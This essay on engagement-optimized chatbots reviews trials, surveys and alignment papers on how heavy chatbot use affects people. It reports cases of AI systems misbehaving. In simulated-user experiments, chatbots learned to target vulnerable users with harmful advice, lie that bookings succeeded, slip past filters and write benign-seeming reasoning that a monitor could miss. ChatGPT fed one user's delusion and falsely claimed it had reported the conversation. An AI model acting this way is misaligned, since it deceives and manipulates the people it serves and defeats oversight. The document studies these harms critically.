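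The other explanation, that heavy use never paid for itself, fits Character.AI's accounts much better. In 2026 the company had 12 million monthly users and spent about 58 cents a month on computing for each of them, while taking in at most 44 cents. It kept people talking, which was also the XiaoIce team's aim, but most users paid nothing, and until the company introduced ads, longer conversations only added to its costs, as at OpenAI.

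PYMNTS reports that companion apps took in $150 million through mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as three years earlier. Some apps earned more per user than others. Sacra estimates that Character.AI's recurring revenue was only $30 million when it had about 20 million monthly users, or $1.50 per user. Replika had far fewer users but earned more from each by relying on subscriptions, and Chai's revenue reached about $40 million. These figures measure revenue, not profit, but they suggest that Character.AI's trouble lay partly in how little it charged.

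Costs are also falling. Sacra reports that a technical improvement in January 2026 halved Character.AI's cost per token. If the new owner could halve the computing bill again, to $3.5 million a month, and keep revenue near its peak, the app would earn more than its computing cost for the first time. Each extra message could then bring in more from ads than it cost to produce. That would give the owner a stronger financial reason to prolong conversations than Character.AI had for most of its history.

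## What heavy chatbot use does to people

Studies often find that heavy chatbot users fare worse than lighter users, although companies that treat engagement as a sign of usefulness assume the opposite. It is hard to tell whether the chatbot is to blame. Spending every evening with one may make someone lonely, but people who are already lonely may also be more likely to use one that much. Randomized trials are the best way to separate these explanations, because they assign people to different kinds of chatbot by chance.

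### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports one of the first large trials, run by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The 981 participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a voice with a neutral manner or a voice with a more engaging one, and to discuss personal topics, practical topics or no set topic. This made nine groups of about 109 people.

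The team measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. None of the assigned conditions significantly affected any of these measures. But participants who chose to use ChatGPT more did consistently worse, whichever group they were in.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper led by OpenAI, reports that most participants used ChatGPT for little more than the required five minutes, while a few used it far longer. The heaviest users ended the month with less contact with other people, more dependence and more problematic use. The correlation between time spent and change in social contact was −0.22, so time spent accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that change.

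Participants chose how long to chat, so this part of the study is observational. A participant who went through a breakup in the second week might have chatted more and gone out less, even if the chatting did no harm. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how people were doing at the start, but that can't correct for what happened to them during the month. To test the effect of time, a trial would have to ask some people to chat for five minutes a day and others for an hour.

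Phang and colleagues also describe an earlier analysis in which voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users after adjusting for time spent. The revised paper by Fang and colleagues no longer reports this effect. Adjusting for time is risky because the type of chatbot may change how long people talk. Among the heaviest tenth of users, the most common condition was the engaging voice with no set topic.

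Fewer than four in ten of the 2,539 people recruited for the trial finished it, so the results may leave out people who reacted differently. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. On average, participants were less lonely after four weeks and saw less of other people, but either change might have happened anyway.

The trial gives developers a reason not to assume that more use means more benefit, since participants who chose to use the chatbot more ended up worse off. It doesn't show that they would have done better if they had used it less.

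### Chatbots against loneliness

Julian De Freitas, who also led the study of how companion apps respond to goodbyes, ran experiments with other colleagues and found that AI companions can reduce loneliness about as much as talking to a person, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. The longest experiment lasted a week.

*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial at the University of British Columbia with a less encouraging result. The researchers assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student, chosen at random. Others chatted with Sam, a chatbot the researchers designed around findings about what makes relationships supportive. The rest wrote one sentence in a journal. Students who texted a peer became about 9 percent less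 lonely, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

With about 100 students per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed a smaller benefit from Sam. The students had also just arrived at university, where a stranger they texted might become a friend. An isolated older person may not have a stranger to text, so for them it might be fairer to compare a chatbot with nothing.

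Both sets of results can be right. A conversation may relieve loneliness for an evening without changing how lonely someone is two weeks later. A person in that position has a good reason to come back each night, so retention would reflect real relief, but it would not show whether they were becoming less lonely.

### Making the same chatbot friendlier

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the engaging and neutral voices differed only in their written instructions. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used a more precise method to vary how much the chatbot acted as if it wanted a relationship with the user. This behavior included joking, claiming feelings and experiences, talking about itself and showing interest in the person.

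A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers found a direction in these numbers, v, that corresponds to relationship-seeking, and added some amount of it while the model wrote:

new activations = original activations + λ × v

At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. A positive λ makes it warmer and more personal, and a negative λ makes it colder and more formal. The team used Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta, at five values of λ from −1 to +1. In a check with 297 people, relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ and the replies stayed coherent.

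In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or government policy, and gave some of the chatbots a memory of earlier chats. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the cold ones in the four-week trial. Effects are in points on a 100-point scale, except in the last two rows, which use standard deviations (SD). An asterisk marks an effect that was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

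| Outcome | Effect of relationship-seeking | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2* | Little change |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 | Benefit faded |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell, faster with the warm versions |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose, faster with the warm versions |
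| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | n/a |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD* | n/a |
| Social health | +0.04 SD* | n/a |

Kirk and colleagues interpret these results using a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. People usually want what they like, but a smoker may crave cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure. Over the four weeks, participants enjoyed the warm chatbots less but grew sadder about losing them. Much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants knew their access was about to end.

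At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 percent did. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, although participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

The first two rows of the table show that the friendly chatbot's lead in engagingness is largest at first, almost three times what it is a month later, and that it has no lead in helpfulness at any point. Companies that have annotators rate engagingness in one sitting therefore measure the lead at its largest. Kirk and colleagues suggest that training on first impressions may help explain why chatbots have become so sociable. They scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale.

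Engagingness and attachment both peaked at a warmth setting of about λ = 0.5, and people found the warmest setting off-putting. A developer who adjusted warmth to please users would therefore end up near the setting at which users became most attached. The typical model released in 2025 behaved like the test chatbot at about λ = 0.28.

### How many became dependent?

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell during the month. In 23 percent of participants, liking fell while wanting rose, which the researchers call a sign that dependency is forming.

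Chance could easily produce that number. Wanting rose in 68 percent of participants and liking fell in 41 percent. If the two were unrelated, about 28 percent (0.68 × 0.41) would show both, which is more than the trial found.

The comparison between versions is better evidence. The researchers express it as the number needed to harm, the number of people who must use the warm version for one more person to show the pattern:

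number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share with the warm version − share with the cold version)

The share was about 4 percentage points higher with the warm versions, or one additional person in every 23. Among people who had a warm chatbot and also discussed personal matters, it was about 9 points higher, or one additional person in every 11. Both results describe a pattern in people's ratings, which is much milder than a diagnosis of addiction.

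The estimate of no effect on emotional health is fairly precise. Its margin of error was 0.05 standard deviations, small enough to rule out an average effect as large as the 0.09 that people gained from quitting Facebook for four weeks. But everyone in the comparison was talking to a chatbot, so the study tested the effect of the chatbot's warmth, not of chatbot use itself. The study's ten minutes a day is also much less than the two hours or so that Character.AI's lawyers described.

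Discussing personal matters rather than policy left people with slightly worse emotional health at the end of the month, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with the single-conversation group suggests that the policy group improved while the personal group stayed the same, so the personal conversations may not so much have harmed people as failed to help them. But they did make people rely on the chatbot more than the policy conversations did, and this difference grew over the month.

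The trial could not measure retention because the researchers paid participants to return every weekday. The researchers found that a friendlier chatbot makes users want more AI companionship, but is no more helpful and does not make them healthier. If this desire leads users to come back, retention will rise without any improvement in their health.

### What ChatGPT's heaviest users do

Trials like these control who gets which chatbot but make people use it somewhat artificially. For the other half of their study, Phang and colleagues looked at ordinary ChatGPT use. They used automated classifiers, with no human readers, to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as users seeking support or the chatbot calling them by pet names.

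Researchers compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of that mode on at least one day. Power users' conversations contained more of every kind of cue the classifiers were designed to detect, sometimes more than twice as many. But most of the roughly 6,000 power users showed any given cue rarely or never. Emotional use was concentrated in the top tenth, and for a few people it appeared in more than half of their conversations.

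Over three months, most power users' conversations did not become more emotional, but a small group's did. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot had encouraged this or something had changed in those people's lives.

Their two studies together give an unusually clear example of selection, the problem that people who choose something may differ from those who don't. On ChatGPT itself, most cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text ones. In the trial, which assigned voice at random, the researchers found no clear increase. People who want an emotional conversation probably choose to speak, so the difference on ChatGPT doesn't show that voice makes people emotional.

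Retention has the same problem. If users of a new voice feature come back more often than other users, the feature may have attracted people who already wanted company. An A/B test avoids this problem, but it still doesn't show whether coming back was good for them.

Averages over all users hide the group that matters most here. Suppose 2 percent of users grow dependent and double their use, while everyone else's stays the same. Average use rises by 2 percent, which a developer would see as a modest success.

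### Companionship and well-being

Emotional conversations are common on Character.AI. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used the app, 237 of whom also shared chat logs. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. Companionship was the main reason for using the app for 12 percent, but 51 percent described their favorite chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner".

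People who used the app for companionship reported lower well-being, whether the researchers identified companionship use from people's stated purpose, their descriptions or their logs. More intense use overall was associated with higher well-being, but this seems to be weak support for engagement as a measure. The intensity scale also asked about emotional connection to chatbots, so people who were happy with their use would have scored higher on it. The association was also absent among the people who shared their logs.

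The paper's summary says that the link between companionship and low well-being was stronger with intense use. The fitted equation shows what this means:

well-being = 0.30 × I − 0.40 × C − 0.31 × I × C + other terms

For most users, whose main purpose was not companionship, each standard deviation of more intense chatbot use went with an increase of 0.30 in well-being. For those who mainly wanted companionship, the corresponding change was −0.01, or almost nothing. Heavy companionship users were therefore no worse off than light ones, but they lacked the advantage that other heavy users had.

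Self-disclosure, meaning willingness to share personal matters with the chatbot, shows a more worrying pattern. Among companionship users, each additional unit of self-disclosure was associated with well-being about 0.30 lower. In friendships between people, opening up usually goes with feeling better. The researchers told Stanford University (2026) that confiding in a chatbot may not help in the same way because it can't confide in return. But people in trouble also have more to confide. Of the conversations with the most self-disclosure, 61 percent involved emotional distress and 18 percent suicidal thoughts. The results for both intensity and disclosure rest on the roughly 130 people who named companionship as their main purpose, and neither was significant when the researchers identified companionship in other ways.

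Press coverage made the findings sound firmer than they were. Stanford University's account says that intense use was associated with poor well-being among people with small social networks, but the paper's own figures suggest the opposite. For people whose number of close friends and relatives was one standard deviation below average, each additional unit of intensity was associated with well-being 0.36 higher, compared with 0.14 higher for people with more close ties than average. Companionship use still did not narrow the gap in well-being between people with few close ties and people with many. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) also implies causation, which a single survey can't establish.

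Many of the people surveyed said their chatbots had helped them by giving emotional support, easing loneliness or improving their mood. Others mentioned excessive use, dependence and withdrawal from other people. These reports deserve some weight, because users know things about their lives that a six-question scale doesn't measure. But the survey included only current users, so it left out anyone who had tried the app and quit in disgust, or had recovered and no longer needed it.

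Repeated surveys can at least show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in four English-speaking countries four times over a year. The sample was 2,149 people, of whom 979 answered every survey, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). People who felt more isolated used chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who increased their use felt more isolated four months after that. On a broader measure of social connection, only the first effect appeared. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory.

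Loneliness seems to increase chatbot use fairly reliably, while the evidence that chatbot use increases loneliness is weaker. The first effect alone makes retention ambiguous. If users become lonelier for reasons unrelated to a chatbot, they may return to it more often, which would raise its retention figures.

### Where researchers agree

In November 2025, Stanford and Anthropic brought researchers together with staff from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, Character.AI and other organizations. The resulting report, *AI Companions* (Linthicum and colleagues, 2026), treats the overall effect of companions as an open question. It lists benefits including less loneliness, practice at social skills and support for people who have no alternative. It also says that the features that provide these benefits can cause dependency, isolation and manipulation.

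Participants broadly agreed that AI companions should help people connect with others, not replace them, but disagreed about how much intimacy a companion should allow and when protecting adults becomes paternalism. They also treated companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category", so ChatGPT or Claude can become a companion even if nobody designed it as one. This fits the British trial, in which a third of participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots.

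The report is a useful summary of expert opinion but adds little independent evidence. Five of its seven authors also wrote the Character.AI study, and the other two work at Anthropic.

### Severe harm to a few people

None of the trials could have revealed much about the worst outcomes. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.07 percent, the MIT and OpenAI trial would have included about one person with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and Kirk's four-week trial one or two. Even if a chatbot doubled the risk of a crisis, neither trial would have detected the increase. Most of what is known about these harms comes from individual cases.

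One of the best documented cases is that of Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness. Over three weeks in May 2025, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the internet's security. ChatGPT wrote more than a million words in the exchange. Brooks repeatedly asked whether he was imagining things, and ChatGPT reassured him that he wasn't.

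Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the transcript and published an analysis in October 2025. When Brooks realized what had happened, ChatGPT told him it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for review, which it had no ability to do. Adler also ran classifiers that OpenAI and MIT had released after their study of emotional use. In a sample of 200 ChatGPT messages from the conversation, the classifiers marked more than 85 percent as showing unwavering agreement and more than 90 percent as affirming that Brooks was special. It is hard to say how unusual this was without the same figures for ordinary conversations. But the classifiers already existed when Brooks was chatting, so OpenAI could have used them to look for conversations like his.

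A case like this can show how a chatbot fed a delusion, step by step, but not how often that happens or whether the person would have become unwell without the chatbot. Some people in crisis will be using ChatGPT just because so many people do. At 0.07 percent, a billion weekly users would include 700,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania. If chatbots had caused or worsened one in a hundred of those cases, that would still be 7,000 people.

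Brooks would have looked like an excellent customer in the usage logs, since he came back day after day and wrote for hours. An A/B test would probably miss cases like his, as it does other rare harms. To find such cases, a developer would have to look at the heaviest users separately and check what they were talking about.

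## When the engagement metric is itself the misaligned goal

A chatbot can pass every safety test and still serve its users badly because of the number its developer is trying to raise. The argument that this is a failure of alignment has four steps:

1. The engagement metric departs from users' interests. If it doesn't, raising it makes people better off, and there is nothing to fix.
2. Training or selection pushes hard on the metric. If developers use it only as an occasional check, the departure does little damage.
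3. The chatbot can change what users want or believe. If it can't, badly served users will sooner or later notice, and the developer can find out by asking them. If it can, their answers may be partly the chatbot's doing.
4. Safety tests don't look for any of this. If they do, the developer can block the chatbot before release, as with other harms.

Chai, Meta and OpenAI have all trained or selected chatbots on signals of use or approval, so the optimization pressure exists. The other steps in the argument need more support.

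### Impulse and reflection

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how a company that sincerely wants to please its users can fail by giving them more of whatever they consume. In the paper's example, a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips might conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest may be hoping the host will take the bowl away.

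In their model, each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the latest item, such as a post or video. The considered self looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. Four quantities describe what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the considered self.
- W is what the user would gain by spending that time on something else.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the considered self still wants more.
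- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user carries on regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two parts. The considered self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W. After that it has had enough, but the user stays for as long as the items keep hooking the impulsive self. This lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. Adding the two parts gives:

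average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, the considered self never opens the app, and both figures are zero. The table shows the calculation for v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 0.833 | 0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
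| Harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Harder still | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Slightly harder again | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Making content more interesting and making it harder to put down can both lengthen a session from five items to six. An A/B test on session length would score these changes equally, even though the first makes the user better off and the second makes them worse off. If the company keeps making content harder to put down, sessions get longer until the user's benefit reaches zero and they quit "cold turkey". The company can't foresee this from its figures, which improve until the user quits.

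Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that is hard to put down may also be better. Suppose that v rises by 0.8 × p in the same example. As p goes from 0 to 0.5, the users' benefit rises from 2.5 to 3.5 and sessions grow from five items to six. If the company keeps optimizing for engagement until sessions are as long as possible, at nearly eleven items, the benefit falls to zero.

The model is based on assumptions rather than data. It treats the preferences users hold on reflection as their real ones, and it assumes that users can predict how a visit will go. People new to companion apps can't, so they might keep opening one even if the visits leave them worse off. But the model fits the experiment on goodbyes, in which a chatbot that hinted it had one more thing to say kept people talking without making the conversation more enjoyable.

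### Gaining by changing the user

Users' preferences stay fixed in this model, but in practice a system that learns from people can also improve its score by making them easier to please. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by learning to predict better or by making its readers more predictable, for instance by driving away those with unusual tastes.

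A common precaution is to train such a system only on its immediate results, so that it cannot learn that changing people improves later results. Krueger and colleagues built a small test of this precaution. A program plays a repeated game in which its reward depends partly on its previous move. Defecting raises the current reward by half a point but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A program trained only on the current round should defect, and with ordinary training it nearly always did.

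The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many copies of the program in parallel and kept replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, giving up reward now for more later, even though each still trained only on the current round.

A company's release cycle resembles that outer loop. The reward model may score only single replies, not whether users return. But if the company keeps whichever version has the most active users after a week, it favors versions that change users early in the week in ways that bring them back later. It can therefore end up with a chatbot that builds a habit in its users, even though the company never trained it to do so.

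Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving the programs between copies of the game, so that no program could benefit from its own earlier moves. The method worked in the small tests but failed in a simulated news recommender. There, the outer loop made predictions more accurate and changed readers' interests faster. The researchers had designed the simulation to allow such changes, so the result shows that selection can amplify a system's influence on people but doesn't measure how strong that influence is in real life.

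In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured how much engagement is lost when a recommender is trained to avoid shifting its users' tastes. Simulated users with certain tastes behaved more predictably, and so were easier to engage. One recommender pursued only the next click, and another pursued long-term engagement. A third also pursued long-term engagement, but its training rewarded items that would have suited the user's original tastes, or the tastes the user would have developed from random recommendations. The table scores each recommender by the user's tastes at the time and by these two other sets of tastes.

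| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next click | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with correction | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that pursued long-term engagement moved users toward one set of tastes and then satisfied those tastes very well. Judged by the users' original tastes, its recommendations were worthless. The correction prevented most of this but reduced engagement by 30 percent, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight, though a company that depends on engagement might disagree. They also designed the simulation so that changing people's tastes would increase engagement, which may not be true of every real system.

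There is some evidence that chatbots can change what real people want. In the four-week British trial, a friendlier chatbot made people want AI companionship more, although it was no more helpful than a colder one.

### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens to a chatbot trained on its users' approval. Language models simulated the users, because deploying a possibly harmful chatbot to real people would have been expensive and perhaps unethical. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training and mostly behaved well at the start.

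In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, who rated the conversations. The researchers then trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations. They did this in four settings.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
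| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Claim it had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after the user tried it | Leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user to go ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed it.

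Real users probably wouldn't all reward a therapy chatbot for encouraging drug use, so the team varied the share of simulated users who did. These users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent and gave better ratings to sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This still happened when the descriptions did not say that the vulnerable users were gullible. At that rate, someone who checked 100 random conversations would expect to find only two with vulnerable users.

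Williams and colleagues then tried adding standard safety examples to the training data, but even when these made up three quarters of it, the chatbot in the therapy setting remained almost as harmful. They also tried four versions of a filter that used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. Filtering often helped, though no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was worse at recognizing.

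Scores on published tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after the harmful training. The chatbot that targeted 2 percent of users scored the same as before training. Adding safety examples improved the therapy chatbot's scores without making it much safer, so a developer who relied on the tests would have thought the problem was solved.

The team also let the chatbot write out private reasoning before it replied. In this reasoning, the chatbot almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, so a monitor searching there for bad intentions could easily miss the problem. The researchers point out that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

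The experiment can't show how many real people reward harmful advice, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond. They also concede that the way these users rated risky advice was unrealistic. But the experiment does show that a chatbot can learn to give harmful advice even when very few users reward it. The chatbot was trained on approval rather than return visits, and training on return visits would sometimes produce different behavior. A traveler who arrives at the airport without a ticket won't come back to the chatbot that claimed to have booked it, so training on retention might discourage that lie. It might not discourage the therapy chatbot's behavior, since someone who wants permission to drink may return for more.

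### Later tests

The closest replication so far is by Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They trained 11 open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three of the four settings. Half of their simulated users were vulnerable, and they measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the rest.

In the therapy setting, larger models did much less harm, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. In the advice and political settings they did more, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72. To find out why, the researchers changed the advice setting step by step to resemble the therapy one. They told the chatbot it was a therapist, described some users as vulnerable, and removed differences in how the two groups wrote. After all three changes, the results came close to those in the therapy setting.

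Larger models seem better both at heeding an explicit warning and at noticing from a user's writing that the user wants approval. Everyday conversations don't include such a warning, so the advice setting is probably the better guide to ordinary use.

Eshuijs and colleagues also found that safety training gives some protection. In the therapy setting, two 7-billion-parameter models without it did about as much harm as the smallest models that had it. The reinforcement learning method may matter too. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, while Williams's team selected the 10 best and 10 worst of 160 conversations, which makes it easier for a rare harmful reply to influence training. Early checks would not have been enough. One 4-billion-parameter model at first showed no sign of targeting vulnerable users but ended up worse than the two smaller models in its family.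 Most of the seven safety benchmarks that Eshuijs and colleagues examined could not predict which models would turn harmful. A sycophancy test predicted this well, but only in the advice setting.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Measures of harm, such as misleading sales claims, rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. Their summary reports a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation on social media, but this figure is for only one model, whose rate rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts. The other model's rate fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent under the same training. El and Zou also asked real people to compare product descriptions, and the participants chose the trained model's version 56 percent of the time. The training therefore made the writing more persuasive to people, but this test did not measure harm.

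In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran classifiers over 1.5 million real conversations with Claude to find those that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. We would expect this if some real users reward harmful replies, as the simulated users did. But people choose which conversations to rate, and they may have liked these for other reasons.

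Some users sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had written, then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, and most of them kept believing the theories. If a survey had later asked these believers whether Claude had helped, they would probably have said yes.

Developers and researchers have started to test for sycophancy and manipulation. OpenAI promised tests for sycophancy after its April 2025 update. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments with people in the United States, Britain and India, which extend tests that Google had reported for its Gemini 3 Pro model. The experiments measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether it changes people's beliefs and behavior on public policy, finance and health. Tests like these should detect a chatbot that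 manipulates people in general, but they could miss one that manipulates only 2 percent of users unless the testers deliberately recruit people similar to those users.

### Three styles of conversation

A made-up example shows why stricter safety rules don't solve the problem. A developer is choosing between three chatbot styles. The return rate is retention after one week. Violations are replies that break the developer's safety rules. Later endorsement is the share of users, including those who have left, who say three months later that they are glad they used the chatbot as they did.

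| Style | Return rate | Violations | Later endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.5% | 0.80 |
| B | 0.46 | 0.5% | 0.74 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.4% | 0.50 |

If the developer allows violations in up to 1 percent of replies, all three styles pass and C ranks first because it has the highest return rate. C also has the fewest violations, so it still ranks first if the developer instead subtracts a penalty for them, however large. Neither the return rate nor the violation rate reflects that half of C's users are not glad they used it, so C ranks first whichever rule the developer uses to combine the two.

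The developer could add endorsement to the score:

score = return rate + w × later endorsement

| Style | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| B | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.57 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.80 | 1.30 |

C's return rate is 0.09 higher than B's and its endorsement is 0.24 lower, so the two tie at w = 0.09 ÷ 0.24, or 0.375. B's return rate is 0.06 higher than A's and its endorsement is 0.06 lower, so they tie at w = 1. C scores highest when w is below 0.375, B when w is between 0.375 and 1, and A when w is above 1. The developer can't determine the right weight by experiment, because the weight expresses how much the developer cares about what users think of their own use.

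Endorsement is a good standard only if the chatbot can't influence it. Suppose style C also convinces people that their time with it was well spent, which raises its endorsement from 0.50 to 0.75 without doing them any more good. C now beats B on both measures, so it scores higher than B at every weight. A scores higher than C only when w is above 3.

### Misalignment or a conflict of interest?

On one view, a chatbot like C is fully misaligned. Krueger and colleagues point out that a metric specifies a goal but not how to reach it. A developer runs into this problem when they reward return visits as a sign of good answers and get a chatbot that brings people back by flattering them. The chatbot that treated 98 percent of users well and exploited the rest also resembles what many alignment researchers fear from more capable systems, which is that they will behave well wherever anyone is likely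 to look and badly elsewhere.

One reply is that the chatbot may not have a goal. Training may have given it a habit of flattery, which it will show even where flattery gains nothing. Such a chatbot won't look for ways around a new rule. The booking chatbot got around its filter only because training continued with the filter in place, and each round rewarded whatever the filter missed. If this is right, the developer can fix the problem by changing the reward and retraining, which is much easier than controlling a system that resists correction. But users who got bad advice were harmed whether or not the chatbot had a goal.

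On another view, this is an ordinary commercial conflict. The chatbot does what its developer wants, which is to bring people back. The remedy would be consumer protection law or competition, as with any product whose maker profits from customers' weaknesses. This view fits a company that sees the harm and releases the product anyway.

The model by Kleinberg and colleagues contains no profit motive. Its company wants only to make users happy and harms them because it misreads their behavior. Developers also sometimes get results they don't want. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update, and the twelfth version of Meta's social chatbot scored well with the reward model while people used it less, which was a failure even commercially. Incentives still matter a great deal because they affect whether a company looks for a gap between engagement and benefit, and what it does if it finds one. Kleinberg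 and colleagues add that even if profit is most of the problem, regulators need to understand users' inner conflicts to decide which practices to restrict.

### Whose preferences should count?

A different objection is that correcting for engagement is paternalistic. Adults who keep coming back have shown what they want, and a developer that decides they shouldn't want it is imposing its own taste. It also isn't obvious that people's considered judgments are always right. Someone who resolves on Sunday to use a companion app less may know better what they need when they're having a bad Wednesday night. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that high ratings for conversations in which people hand over their decisions could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and that deferring isn't harmful in itself.

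*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how hard it is to find a neutral rule. In one example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and order fast food, so the assistant has to go against one of her wishes.

Their other main example concerns Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. By his original preferences, showing him one is worth −100 points. But it also turns him into a believer, and each one after that is worth +100. If the system scores each moment by what Bob wants at that moment, converting him is the best policy whenever the interaction lasts more than two steps. If it always uses his original preferences, it doesn't show him any. But a chatbot that followed this second rule would keep encouraging a user's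 unhealthy patterns of thought after the user had begun to question them.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either rewards influence people may not want or is too cautious to be very useful. Their own proposal permits a policy only if every version of the person it could produce would like the policy at least as much as having no system. In Bob's case, the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing.

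This makes it harder to say what a developer should do, but it isn't a reason to optimize for engagement. A company that trains on return visits has also chosen to serve the version of the user who responds to a notification in the moment. The chatbot has to have some style, and using usage data to choose it is no more neutral than asking people.

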